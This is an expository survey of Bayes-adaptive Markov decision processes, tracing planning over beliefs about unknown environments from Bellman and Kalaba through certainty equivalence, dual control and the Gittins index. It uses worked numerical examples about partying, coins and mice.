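# Bayes-Adaptive Markov Decision Processes: Planning with a Belief over Possible Environments

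## Planning in a known environment and in an unknown one

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment whose rules it does not fully know. The agent assigns a probability to each possible set of rules, revises those probabilities as it sees the results of its actions, and uses them to plan. The idea dates from 1959 and is now part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions by interacting with its environment. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) lists robotics, game playing, tutoring systems, portfolio management and the design of medical treatments among the areas that involve sequential decisions under uncertainty.

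The model combines the Markov decision process, a framework for planning when the rules are known, with Bayes' rule, which specifies how an observation should change a probability.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent sees the current *state*, which includes everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next, and chooses an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result is, and the process moves to a new state, partly by chance. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means we assume this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The *environment* is the transition probabilities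 together with the rewards.

*Decision Processes*, a textbook treatment of the subject, gives a small example. Each weekend Sam is either healthy or sick, and either relaxes or goes to a party. Sam always enjoys partying more than relaxing, but parties make illness more likely. The first two columns of numbers below define the environment, and the last column gives the result of the calculation that follows.

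| State | Action | Reward | Probability of being healthy next weekend | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 | 35.10 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.70 | 35.71 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.50 | 23.81 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.10 | 22.00 |

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "party when healthy, relax when sick". To compare policies, Sam needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The usual choice is the discounted *return*,

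r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

in which the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 counts as 8 if it comes a weekend later and as 6.4 if it comes two weekends later. Discounting keeps the sum finite even when the process never ends. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also gives it a concrete reading: a discount factor of γ amounts to assuming that the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward.

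The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. Sam could find it by evaluating all four possible policies, but larger problems quickly have too many to evaluate. *Decision Processes* counts about 10⁶⁰ policies for a robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves from each.

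Dynamic programming avoids the enumeration. Bellman (1954) built it on a simple principle: whatever the first decision turns out to be, the decisions after it must be the best ones for the state that results. The best return over N stages therefore follows from the best return over N − 1 stages. In *A Markovian decision process* (1957), Bellman went on to study the long-run behaviour of a recurrence that had come out of an industrial problem, the replacement of equipment. For an MDP with discounting, the same principle gives what is now the *Bellman equation*:

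V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here V(s) is the value of state s under an optimal policy, R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The expression in brackets is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally from then on. There is one such equation per state, and because V appears on both sides, each is a condition that the true values must satisfy.

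Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution, starting with a value of 0 for both states. The first pass compares only immediate rewards, so partying looks best in both states, and the values become 10 for healthy and 2 for sick. On the second pass, partying while healthy is worth 10 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) = 16.08 and relaxing is worth 14.68. When Sam is sick, relaxing is now better than partying, at 4.8 against 4.24, because the calculation includes the better chance of recovery. Each further pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, and the values settle at 35.71 for healthy and 23.81 for sick. Substituting both values into the right-hand side of the equation confirms the first, since 10 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 35.71 + 0.3 × 23.81) = 35.71. The optimal policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick.

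Sam can do all of this arithmetic before the first weekend. The policy won't change after that, because Sam can't learn anything new about the rules from later observations.

### When the transition probabilities are unknown

Now Sam does not know how likely a party is to lead to illness, and considers two *candidate environments*. A healthy Sam who parties stays healthy with probability 0.8 in the mild environment and 0.2 in the harsh one. Everything else in the table stays the same.

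Solving the Bellman equation for each candidate environment gives different optimal policies. In the mild environment, Sam should party when healthy, and the healthy state has a value of 39.47. In the harsh environment, Sam should relax every weekend, and the healthy state has a value of 32.81. Sam doesn't know which environment is real and can find out only by partying while healthy, because relaxing has the same consequences in both.

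This conflict is the *exploration–exploitation* trade-off. An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best given what it knows, and explores when it takes an action partly to learn from the result. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online shop that recommends products to customers. The shop can keep showing the products that have sold best so far, or try others that may sell worse but may help it learn something about what customers want.

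To weigh the two, Sam needs a measure of how plausible each candidate is. In the Bayesian approach this is a *belief*, a probability distribution over the candidate environments. The belief before any data is the *prior*; the belief after some data is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(environment | data) = P(data | environment) × P(environment) / P(data).

The denominator is the total probability of the data over all candidates, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

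Suppose the prior gives each candidate 0.5. Sam parties while healthy and stays healthy, an outcome with probability 0.8 in the mild environment and 0.2 in the harsh one. The posterior probability of the mild environment is then

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

If Sam had fallen sick, the probability would have dropped to 0.2. The posterior serves as the prior for the next observation, so a second healthy outcome would raise the probability from 0.8 to about 0.94. The order of the weekends makes no difference, and the agent can apply the rule to its entire history of states and actions at once, as in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012). Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the candidate environments, and an environment that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the data.

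The example has only two candidates, but often an agent can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for an unknown probability, so its belief is a density over infinitely many candidates. Computing the posterior is difficult in general, but some families of priors require only counting outcomes. If the prior for Sam's probability of staying healthy is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, each healthy outcome after a party adds 1 to α and each sick outcome adds 1 to β. The agent can store this belief as two numbers, however long the history.

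Sam can use a belief about the environment to calculate the value of exploring. If Sam starts out healthy, there are three plans to compare. The first is to relax every weekend. The second is to party whenever healthy and relax whenever sick. The third is to party once, then follow the second plan if still healthy and the first if sick.

| Plan | Value if mild | Value if harsh | Average under the prior |
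|---|---|---|---|
| Always relax | 32.81 | 32.81 | 32.81 |
| Party whenever healthy | 39.47 | 24.19 | 31.83 |
| Party once, then decide | 38.76 | 27.87 | 33.32 |

The trial party comes out ahead by half a point, even though relaxing looks better to anyone who averages the two candidates, plans as if a party left Sam healthy with probability 0.5, and never revises that figure. The third plan is still not the best available, because Sam ignores what happens after the first weekend. A better plan would also respond to the second and third results, and would take those future responses into account from the start. From 1959 onwards, researchers tackled the problem of computing such a plan by making the agent's knowledge part of the state.

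### Chance and ignorance

Sam faces two kinds of uncertainty. Even if Sam knew the environment was the mild one, a party would still lead to illness one time in five, and no amount of experience would remove that risk. This uncertainty, which comes from chance within an environment, is called *aleatoric*. Sam also doesn't know which environment is real, and this *epistemic* uncertainty shrinks with every party.

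Someone who knows the environment and someone who doesn't can make the same forecast for a single weekend. Under the even prior, the probability that the first party leaves Sam healthy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Suppose Alex faces the same choices but knows that the probability is 0.5. After one healthy outcome, Sam raises the probability to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while Alex stays at 0.5. Their best plans also differ. For Alex, partying once and then deciding is worth only 30.75, against 32.81 for always relaxing, because the result of the party gives Alex no new information about the probability. The trial is worthwhile for Sam because observing the result can reduce Sam's uncertainty.

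An agent that confuses the two will explore in the wrong places. Murphy describes the "noisy TV problem", which affects agents that earn a bonus for reaching states they cannot predict. Such an agent can end up watching a screen of random static, which it can never predict and learns nothing from.

Sam always knows whether Sam is healthy and is uncertain only about the rules. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state directly and receives only observations that depend on it and may be noisy or ambiguous. The agent must therefore choose its actions based on its history, or on a probability distribution over the possible current states that it computes from that history. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to this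 problem. An MDP with unknown transition probabilities can be treated as a POMDP in which those probabilities are a hidden part of the state that never changes.

### Regret and lasting mistakes

The averages in the table of plans depend on the prior, and somebody with a different prior would get different averages. *Regret* is a yardstick that does without one. It is the difference between the expected return of a policy that is optimal for the true environment and the expected return that the agent achieves:

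regret = V(optimal policy, true environment) − V(agent's policy, true environment).

In the mild environment, always relaxing has a regret of 39.47 − 32.81 = 6.66. In the harsh one, partying whenever healthy has a regret of 8.62. Partying once and then deciding has a regret of 0.71 in the mild environment and 4.94 in the harsh one, so it has the smallest worst-case regret of the three policies.

Here the same plan has both the highest expected return and the smallest worst-case regret, but this is not always the case. If we raise the prior probability of the harsh environment to 0.9, the trial party's expected return falls to 28.96, below the 32.81 for always relaxing, while its worst-case regret remains the smallest. An agent that maximizes expected return under a prior can use what it already knows, but the prior may be poor. Minimizing the largest possible regret requires no prior, but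 the agent's designer has to supply the method of exploration, which in the Bayesian case follows from the prior.

Much of reinforcement learning theory concerns how fast regret grows with experience. Suppose an agent plays many episodes of H steps each in an environment with S states and A actions. Murphy gives the best achievable worst-case regret after T total steps as roughly proportional to √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the agent's average shortfall per step from not knowing the environment tends to zero.

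That comfort depends on each episode starting afresh, so that a bad action can spoil at most the rest of its own episode. Sam can also recover within an episode, since relaxing while sick gives an even chance of being well by the next weekend. Suppose instead that in one of the candidate environments a party could cause a permanent illness, a state with reward 0 that no action leaves. Sam might then learn which environment is real only by falling permanently ill, when the knowledge is no longer useful, and a plan that begins with a trial party could be the worst of the three. The problem is then how an agent should act when its actions also change what it knows and some mistakes cannot be undone.

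## 1959 to 1967: the agent's knowledge becomes part of the state

A trial party gives Sam a higher expected return than either of the simpler plans, but comparing plans one at a time is not a good way to find the best one. Bellman and Kalaba (1959) presented a general method in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*. They kept the principle behind the Bellman equation but expanded the state to include what the decision maker knows.

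### The information pattern

Bellman and Kalaba sorted decision problems into levels. At level zero, every action has one certain result. At level one, chance affects the result, but the decision maker knows the probabilities, as Sam did in the original table. At level two, the probabilities are fixed, but the decision maker does not know them.

To make level two precise, they assumed that the decision maker starts with an estimate of the unknown probabilities, treats it as correct until more information arrives, and has a rule for revising it. The state then pairs the physical state with an *information pattern*, which is the current estimate. After each action, the decision maker observes the new physical state and uses it to revise the information pattern, with one stage fewer to go. The value of a pair with N stages left therefore follows from the values of pairs with N − 1 stages left,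 as in any other dynamic program.

Mathematicians could use this recurrence to prove that optimal policies exist, but a computer could not solve it because the information pattern was a whole probability distribution, and no table can list a value for every possible distribution. Bellman and Kalaba avoided this problem by assuming that the decision maker knows the form of the distribution and lacks only the values of a few parameters. If every revision produces another distribution in the same family, a few numbers can represent the whole distribution.

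Their example is a controller that tries to keep a number u close to zero. At each stage the controller chooses a correction v of limited size, and u changes to cu + v + r, where c is a known constant and r is a random disturbance. The disturbance is 1 with an unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. After m ones and n zeros, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each possible p by pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ and rescales the result. Once the controller has fixed a prior, the counts m and n determine the entire posterior, so the three numbers u, m and n describe the state completely. If each stage costs w times the square of the new u, the lowest expected cost with N stages left is

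F(N; u, m, n) = minᵥ { p̂ [w(cu + v + 1)² + F(N − 1; cu + v + 1, m + 1, n)] + (1 − p̂) [w(cu + v)² + F(N − 1; cu + v, m, n + 1)] }.

Here p̂ is the expected value of p given the counts. For a uniform prior, it is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). (Bellman and Kalaba also add a penalty at the last stage for the final distance from zero.) Statisticians call m and n *sufficient statistics* because nothing else in the history, such as the order of the disturbances, would change the posterior.

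The controller in this example never has to explore, because every correction yields the same information. Whatever correction it chose, it can work out the disturbance from the change in u. The method also covers problems in which the agent learns more from some actions than from others.

Kohar (2023), in *Bayes-Adaptive Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1956 article on the design of experiments, in which Bellman put information about an unknown parameter into the state.

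### From an unknown environment to a known problem

The pair of physical state and belief is now called a *hyperstate*. Duff and Barto used the word in 1996, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, when describing Bellman and Kalaba's solution. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process is an MDP whose states are hyperstates. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit the model to work that Michael Duff published in 2002.

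Deriving it takes only Bayes' rule and the ordinary Bellman equation. Let θ stand for a candidate environment, with transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, θ), and let b(θ) be the probability that the agent currently gives it. The agent is in hyperstate (s, b) and considers action a. It first needs the probability of each possible next state. Since it does not know θ, it averages over the candidates:

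P(s′ | s, a, b) = Σ_θ b(θ) P(s′ | s, a, θ).

This average is the *posterior predictive*. Next, the agent works out what it would believe after seeing s′. Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = b(θ) P(s′ | s, a, θ) / P(s′ | s, a, b),

and the denominator is the posterior predictive again. Chance plays no part in this second step, because each combination of s, b, a and s′ leads to exactly one new belief. The probability of moving from (s, b) to (s′, b′) is therefore just the posterior predictive probability of s′. With these transition probabilities, and with rewards that the agent already knows, the Bellman equation becomes

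V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ].

A policy that takes a maximizing action in every hyperstate is *Bayes-optimal*.

The environment is still unknown, but V is the only unknown in the equation. Suppose Sam is healthy and gives the mild environment a probability of 0.5. A party leads to the hyperstate (healthy, 0.8) or to (sick, 0.2), each with probability 0.5. Relaxing leads to (healthy, 0.5) with probability 0.95 and to (sick, 0.5) with probability 0.05. Sam can write down these transitions, and those from every later hyperstate, without knowing which environment is real. The whole plan, including what to do after each possible series of results, can therefore be ready before the first weekend.

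Each party that leaves a healthy Sam healthy multiplies the odds on the mild environment by 4, and each party that makes Sam ill divides them by 4. Sam's belief therefore depends only on a whole number k, the healthy outcomes minus the sick ones. Solving the Bellman equation over k gives a policy in which Sam parties when healthy as long as k is zero or more, and relaxes for good once k falls to −1. From a healthy start, this policy is worth 33.44, against 33.32 for partying once and then deciding. It is worth more because Sam can still respond to later results. After a good first party, Sam stops if the illnesses come to outnumber the good outcomes, whereas the earlier plan had Sam party whenever healthy forever.

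The equation contains no bonus for exploring. The reward depends only on the physical state and the action, and information is valuable only because a better-informed agent can collect more reward later. Duff and Barto concluded that the exploration–exploitation problem was already solved in principle for anyone willing to take a Bayesian view.

The choice of prior matters because a different prior leads to a different BAMDP with a different optimal policy. Except in trivial cases, no policy is best under every possible value of the unknown parameter (van Hee, 1978). Van Hee describes the prior as weights that express how important each value is to the decision maker. Once the weights are fixed, the original problem and the one over hyperstates are equivalent. Several authors suggested this equivalence in the 1960s, and van Hee credits Hinderer with the first systematic proof, in 1970, for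 problems with countably many states and actions.

### Two coins

An even smaller problem isolates the value of information. An agent has two coins and a fixed number of flips, and earns 1 each time a coin lands heads. One coin is known to land heads with probability 0.55. The agent has a uniform prior over the other coin's probability of heads, so it expects heads on that coin's first flip with probability 0.5. One head would raise this to 2/3, and one tail would lower it to 1/3. The problem has no physical state, so the hyperstate consists only of the belief and the number of flips left.

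With one flip left, the agent should take the known coin, since 0.55 is more than 0.5 and there will be no chance to use anything it learns. With two flips left, starting with the known coin is worth 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. If the agent starts with the unknown coin, it can flip that coin again after a head and switch to the known coin after a tail, which is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

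The agent gives up 0.05 on the first flip by starting with the unknown coin. Half of the time, it can then replace a probability of 0.55 with one of 2/3 on the second flip, which gains it 0.5 × (2/3 − 0.55) = 0.058 on average.

Exploring is more valuable when there is more time to use the result. With three flips left, starting with the unknown coin is worth 1.725, against 1.65 for flipping the known coin throughout. The known coin's break-even probability, above which the agent would prefer it from the start, is 0.5 with one flip left, 0.556 with two and 0.591 with three. Break-even values of this kind later led to the Gittins index, a shortcut for problems in which the agent divides its time among independent options.

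The Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum built a theory around the same conflict in 1960 and named it *dual control*, because a controller's signals both steer a system and reveal how it responds. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues place the beginnings of model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning in this literature, which developed alongside the work on dynamic programming. Riordon (1967) combined the two in a PhD thesis that applied dual control to Markov processes and included a Bayesian approach.

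### A hidden part that never changes

Control theorists were also working on the problems now known as POMDPs. In 1965, Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* and a paper by Aoki showed how to replace the hidden state with a probability distribution that the controller updates by Bayes' rule.

An MDP with unknown transition probabilities takes this form if we treat the pair (s, θ) as the full state. The agent sees s but not θ. An action moves s according to the transition probabilities of θ, and leaves θ as it was:

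P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = P(s′ | s, a, θ) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise.

The observation is the new physical state. In any POMDP the agent can plan over its beliefs, because it always knows what it believes even when it doesn't know the state. Doing this for the pair (s, θ) gives exactly the BAMDP, since the agent knows s and needs a belief only over θ.

In most POMDPs the hidden state changes, so information goes out of date. A robot that knows its position now may be lost again ten steps later. In a BAMDP the hidden part is the environment's rules, which stay fixed, so what Sam learns at the first party is still true at the fiftieth. The agent also expects its probabilities to stay the same on average. Before the first party, Sam gives the mild environment a probability of 0.5 and expects the result to change it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances, which averages to 0.5. If Sam could predict that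 the next result would raise the probability, Sam should already have raised it.

All of this requires the true environment to stay the same. If the risk of illness changed with the seasons, the state would have to include the season. Otherwise, a belief formed in summer could mislead Sam in winter.

### A finite list of candidates

Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, an MIT report adapted from a doctoral thesis, studied two forms of belief. In the first, which Silver called a *multi-matrix* process, one of several known transition matrices governs the process throughout, and the decision maker assigns a probability to each matrix being the one in force.

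Silver's example is a game between two friends, Bob and Ray. Bob has two identical-looking white mice and has put one of them in a pair of connected cages. Ray has to say which mouse it is, and he knows how each one behaves. When mouse 1 is in the first cage, it stays there for the next period with probability 0.1, while mouse 2 stays with probability 0.5. Saying "mouse 1" when it is mouse 2 costs Ray 5, and the opposite mistake costs him 16. Before answering, he may pay to watch the next transition, which costs 0.5 if the mouse stays in the first cage and 1 if it moves to the second.

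Let q be Ray's probability for mouse 1. If the mouse is in the first cage and Ray can watch at most once, the solution is as follows.

| Probability q of mouse 1 | Best choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.194 | Say "mouse 2" | 16q |
| 0.194 to 0.407 | Watch once, then answer | 3.25 − 0.70q |
| Above 0.407 | Say "mouse 1" | 5 − 5q |

At q = 0.3, for instance, answering at once costs at least 3.5 on average, and watching first brings this down to 3.04.

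The optimal cost is made up of straight lines. One plan is to watch once, then say "mouse 2" if the mouse stays and "mouse 1" if it moves. Including the cost of watching, this plan costs 2.55 on average if the animal is mouse 1 and 3.25 if it is mouse 2. Ray's expected cost is the average of the two weighted by the belief, 2.55q + 3.25(1 − q), which is the middle line in the table. The expected cost of any fixed plan is also a straight line in q, because the belief only sets the weights in this average. At each q, the optimal cost is the lowest of these lines.

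Silver proved that the optimal cost is a *piecewise linear* function of the belief for any number of candidate matrices and any number of remaining observations. In problems with rewards, we take the highest line at each point instead of the lowest. The exact solution therefore needs only a finite list of lines for each physical state and number of steps left, even though there are infinitely many beliefs. The list can grow quickly. When the mouse is in the second cage, the cost has three pieces if Ray can watch once and five if he can watch twice. Smallwood and Sondik proved the corresponding result for POMDPs in 1973, and later approximation methods relied on it.

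Ray's choices don't affect the mouse, so the only decision is when to stop watching. Silver also considered a version in which the decision maker's actions change the transition probabilities, as Sam's do, but judged it very hard to analyze and left it for later research.

### Counts instead of a list

A list works when there are only a few possible explanations. For an agent that can't rule out any transition probabilities, Silver used the *Dirichlet distribution*, which he called the multidimensional Beta distribution. It extends the Beta distribution from two possible outcomes to any number.

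For each state and action, the agent keeps one positive number for each possible next state. Call these numbers φ₁, …, φₖ. They define a density over the unknown probabilities p₁, …, pₖ that is proportional to

p₁^(φ₁ − 1) × p₂^(φ₂ − 1) × … × pₖ^(φₖ − 1).

Observing a transition to state i adds 1 to φᵢ and changes nothing else. If Φ is the sum of all the φᵢ, the posterior predictive probability of state i is φᵢ/Φ. The variance of pᵢ, which Kohar gives along with the mean, is

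(φᵢ/Φ)(1 − φᵢ/Φ) / (Φ + 1),

so a larger total means a firmer belief. Counts of 1 and 1 give the same forecast as counts of 100 and 100, but one more observation moves the first forecast from 0.5 to 0.667 and the second only to 0.502.

Martin (1967), in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, a book that began as an MIT thesis, treated the whole transition matrix in this way. According to Osgood (1972), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Applied to the Finite State Markov Decision Problem*, Martin showed that a *matrix beta* prior, an extension of the Beta distribution to whole transition matrices, is still matrix beta after any observed transitions. An agent with a prior of this kind can store its belief as a table of counts and plan with the equation

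V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ (φ(s, a, s′) / Φ(s, a)) V(s′, φ′) ],

in which φ′ is the table φ with 1 added to the entry for (s, a, s′).

A Dirichlet distribution is easy to update, but once the expected probabilities are fixed, a single total determines all the variances, so the agent cannot set its uncertainty about each probability separately. Silver looked for a more flexible family that would be just as easy to update and did not find one. In one of his examples, the modeller expects four outcomes to have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and wants variances of 0.008 for the second and 0.001 for the third. The closest fit, with a total of 47, gives them variances of about 0.003 and 0.004, which makes the modeller less certain about the third probability than about the second.

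Models of this type also usually assume that the probabilities for different states and actions are independent, so trying an action in one state teaches the agent nothing about that action in other states. With a list of candidates, the agent can learn about one state from what happens in another. When Ray sees the mouse stay in the first cage, it becomes more likely that the mouse is mouse 2, and therefore more likely that it will behave as mouse 2 does in the second cage.

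### How fast the problem grows

Even with finitely many physical states, a BAMDP usually has infinitely many hyperstates. Van Hee notes that a numerical solution is still possible, because a calculation that looks n steps ahead involves only finitely many paths. Discounting limits the value of later rewards. Sam's rewards are at most 10, so with γ = 0.8 everything after the first n weekends is worth at most 50 × 0.8ⁿ, and looking 18 weekends ahead is enough to bring this below 1.

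Planning is difficult because there are so many possible histories. If the agent has A actions and each can lead to any of S states, there are (SA)ᵗ possible histories of t steps. Even a fixed sequence of actions has Sᵗ possible histories, the figure Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give for the number of reachable hyperstates. Duff and Barto write that the number of hyperstates to examine grows exponentially with the horizon, and they quote Bellman's name for this difficulty, the "problem of the expanding grid".

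These figures count histories, but many histories lead to the same hyperstate. With the unknown coin, for example, the agent has the same belief after heads then tails as after tails then heads. A program that stores each set of counts once therefore needs much less computation. The number of ways to distribute t transitions over d counts is the binomial coefficient C(t + d − 1, d − 1), and an MDP with unknown transition probabilities has d = S²A. The table compares the number of histories with the number of sets of counts after 20 steps. For the MDPs, the last column is an upper limit, because some combinations of counts cannot occur along a single path.

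| Problem | Counts to keep | Histories | Distinct sets of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown coin | 2 | 1.0 million | 21 |
| Two unknown coins | 4 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,771 |
| MDP with 2 states and 2 actions | 8 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 888,030 |
| MDP with 5 states and 2 actions | 50 | 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

For a given MDP, the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, while the number of distinct sets of counts grows only polynomially. The degree of that polynomial is S²A − 1, which is already 49 for five states and two actions. Merging histories makes the coin problems easy but still leaves far too many hyperstates to examine in the five-state problem.

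Silver observed that, with a finite list of candidate matrices, adding physical states lengthens one dimension of the table of values, while each extra candidate adds a new dimension. A list of two or three candidates can therefore be manageable even when the process has many states.

Osgood complained that the MIT work Martin summarized offered no way to choose a decision. Van Hee, however, reports that Martin did study how to solve the problem over hyperstates by successive approximation, and found that examples with only two states and two actions took a great deal of computing time. In 1973 Satia and Lave still described problems with four states and two actions as moderate in size.

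## 1965 to 2013: rules that avoid planning over knowledge

For an MDP with five states and two actions, planning 20 steps ahead may mean covering about 10¹⁷ sets of counts. From 1965 onwards, researchers developed four main kinds of rule that require far less computation: acting on the average of the belief, ranking options by an index, acting on a random draw from the belief, and adding a bonus to the reward for actions that the agent has rarely tried. Under each, the agent still updates its belief by Bayes' rule, but it skips at least part of the planning for how later observations will change that belief.

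### Certainty equivalence

The simplest rule replaces the belief with its average. At each step the agent computes the posterior predictive probabilities, solves the MDP with those transition probabilities, and takes the action that is optimal in it. It then updates its belief and repeats the process, so it has only one ordinary MDP to solve per step. The rule is usually called *certainty equivalence*, because the agent treats its current estimate as if it were certain. Duff and Barto attribute the suggestion to a 1965 MIT technical report by Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller.

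Under an even prior, a party leaves Sam healthy with an average probability of 0.5. Partying would be optimal only if this probability were at least 0.607, so Sam relaxes, learns nothing about parties, and so never stops relaxing. The rule has an expected value of 32.81, compared with 33.44 for the Bayes-optimal policy. The gap looks small because it averages over both environments. If the environment is mild, Sam loses 6.66.

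A more hopeful prior only delays the problem. If Sam starts with a probability of 0.8, the rule recommends a party. But once illnesses outnumber healthy outcomes by one, the belief falls back to 0.5 and the rule never recommends another party. In the mild environment this happens with probability 1/4, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy, from the same start, stops the parties for good with probability 1/16.

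Cozzolino and his co-authors recognized that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, the agent may never collect the data that would correct this impression. Duff and Barto connect this flaw with Borkar and Varaiya's 1979 work on identification. Under certainty equivalence, a system can evolve in the same way for the true value of a parameter and a false one, in which case no amount of data can distinguish them. The rule therefore does not guarantee, in general, that the agent will end up with a good policy.

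### Caution and probing

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, identified what certainty equivalence leaves out by approximating the expected cost of an action as the sum of three terms. The first is the cost if all the estimates were exact. The second, the *caution* term, covers uncertainty that the action cannot reduce but whose effect on the cost it can increase. The third, the *probing* term, covers the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes its later decisions. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by choosing actions that provide information.

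Their example is a number x that starts at zero and at each step becomes ax + bu + c plus random noise. The controller chooses the input u and knows a and c, but not b. It acts twice, and incurs a penalty for large inputs and for values of x far from zero. Since b multiplies u, a large input makes the next x harder to predict, which is a reason for caution, but it also makes b easier to infer from the result, which is a reason to probe.

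Bar-Shalom and Tse compared several methods in seven settings, with 10,000 simulated runs for each. Three of the settings show the range of outcomes. Each cell gives the first input and the average cost.

| Setting | Certainty equivalence | Bar-Shalom and Tse | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected b is −0.5 | 5.30, cost 17.18 | 2.00, cost 12.65 | 2.46, cost 12.50 |
| Expected b is 0 | 0, cost 24.10 | 2.40, cost 18.70 | 1.67, cost 17.60 |
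| Smaller c, no cost on the first x | 0.34, cost 0.656 | 0.08, cost 0.681 | 0.85, cost 0.605 |

In the first setting, certainty equivalence uses more than twice the best input because it ignores the risk of being wrong about b. In the second, b is as likely to be positive as negative, so an input has no effect on average. Certainty equivalence therefore sets the input to zero, so the controller learns nothing about b before its last decision. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method removes most of the extra cost in both settings. In the third, it is too cautious and does worse than certainty equivalence, and they concluded that none of the approximate methods they tested was best in every setting.

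### The Gittins index

For one class of problems, the *multi-armed bandit*, a rule that takes little computation gives exactly the Bayes-optimal policy. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with its own state. The chosen arm gives a reward and changes state, while the others stay as they were. The two coins are a bandit, and the state of the unknown coin is its counts of heads and tails.

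Gittins and Jones (1974) and Gittins (1979) showed that the agent can act optimally by computing a single number, called an index, for each arm from that arm's state alone and always choosing the arm with the highest index. The lecture slides *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning* (2021) remark that the existence of such a rule is far from obvious. With ten arms of 100 possible states each, the agent needs only 1,000 index values instead of a plan over 10²⁰ joint states.

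The index depends on *stopping rules*. A stopping rule specifies, from the results so far, when to quit playing an arm. If τ is the number of plays before quitting, which must be at least one, the Gittins index of an arm in state x is

G(x) = max over stopping rules of E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

An arm's Gittins index is the highest reward per unit of discounted time that the arm can provide to someone who can stop pulling it at any time. One example is the unknown coin with a uniform prior and γ = 0.8.

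| Stopping rule | Reward per unit of discounted time |
|---|---|
| Flip once | 0.500 |
| Flip once, and continue forever if it lands heads | 0.611 |
| Flip until the first tail | 0.629 |

The index is the maximum over all stopping rules, so it is at least 0.629. An agent that expects this coin to land heads with probability 0.5 should therefore choose it over one that it knows lands heads with probability 0.62. The index's excess over 0.5 is what the agent can gain by learning about the coin. The survey page *Gittins Allocation Indices* explains that, for some discount factors, published tables give the index for different numbers of plays and payoffs.

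To see why it is enough to look at one arm at a time, suppose a casino charges a fee for every play. An arm's index is the highest fee at which a player who may stop at any time can still break even on average. The casino starts each arm at that fee. Whenever an arm's index falls below its current fee, the casino lowers the fee to match, so that continuing is again a fair game. No strategy can then make a profit on average, so the expected discounted rewards of any strategy are at most the expected discounted fees it pays.

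An arm's fees never rise, and their sequence depends only on that arm's own results, not on when the player plays it. Early payments count for more, so always playing the arm with the highest fee pays the largest discounted total. A player who always chooses the highest index does this, and also breaks even because they never leave an arm while its index is above its fee. Their expected rewards therefore equal the largest total that any strategy could pay in fees, and no strategy can earn more. El Karoui and Karatzas (1993), in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time*, gave a constructive proof that also covers arms whose behaviour depends on their entire history.

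The argument requires discounting and arms that don't change state while the agent plays the others. Sam's two actions don't satisfy the second condition. After a party that ends in illness, Sam can't party while healthy until he or she recovers, and how quickly that happens depends on what Sam does while ill. The value of each action therefore depends on the other, so in general Sam can't choose between them by computing a separate number for each.

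Duff and Barto's *local bandit approximation* (1996) was an attempt to use the index anyway. The agent considers only the times when the process returns to its current state. Each action available there starts an excursion, during which the agent follows the certainty-equivalent policy until it returns. There is only one state on this timescale, so each action behaves like a bandit arm whose plays vary in duration. The agent computes an index for each action, takes the action with the highest index, updates its belief and builds a new local bandit in the next state.

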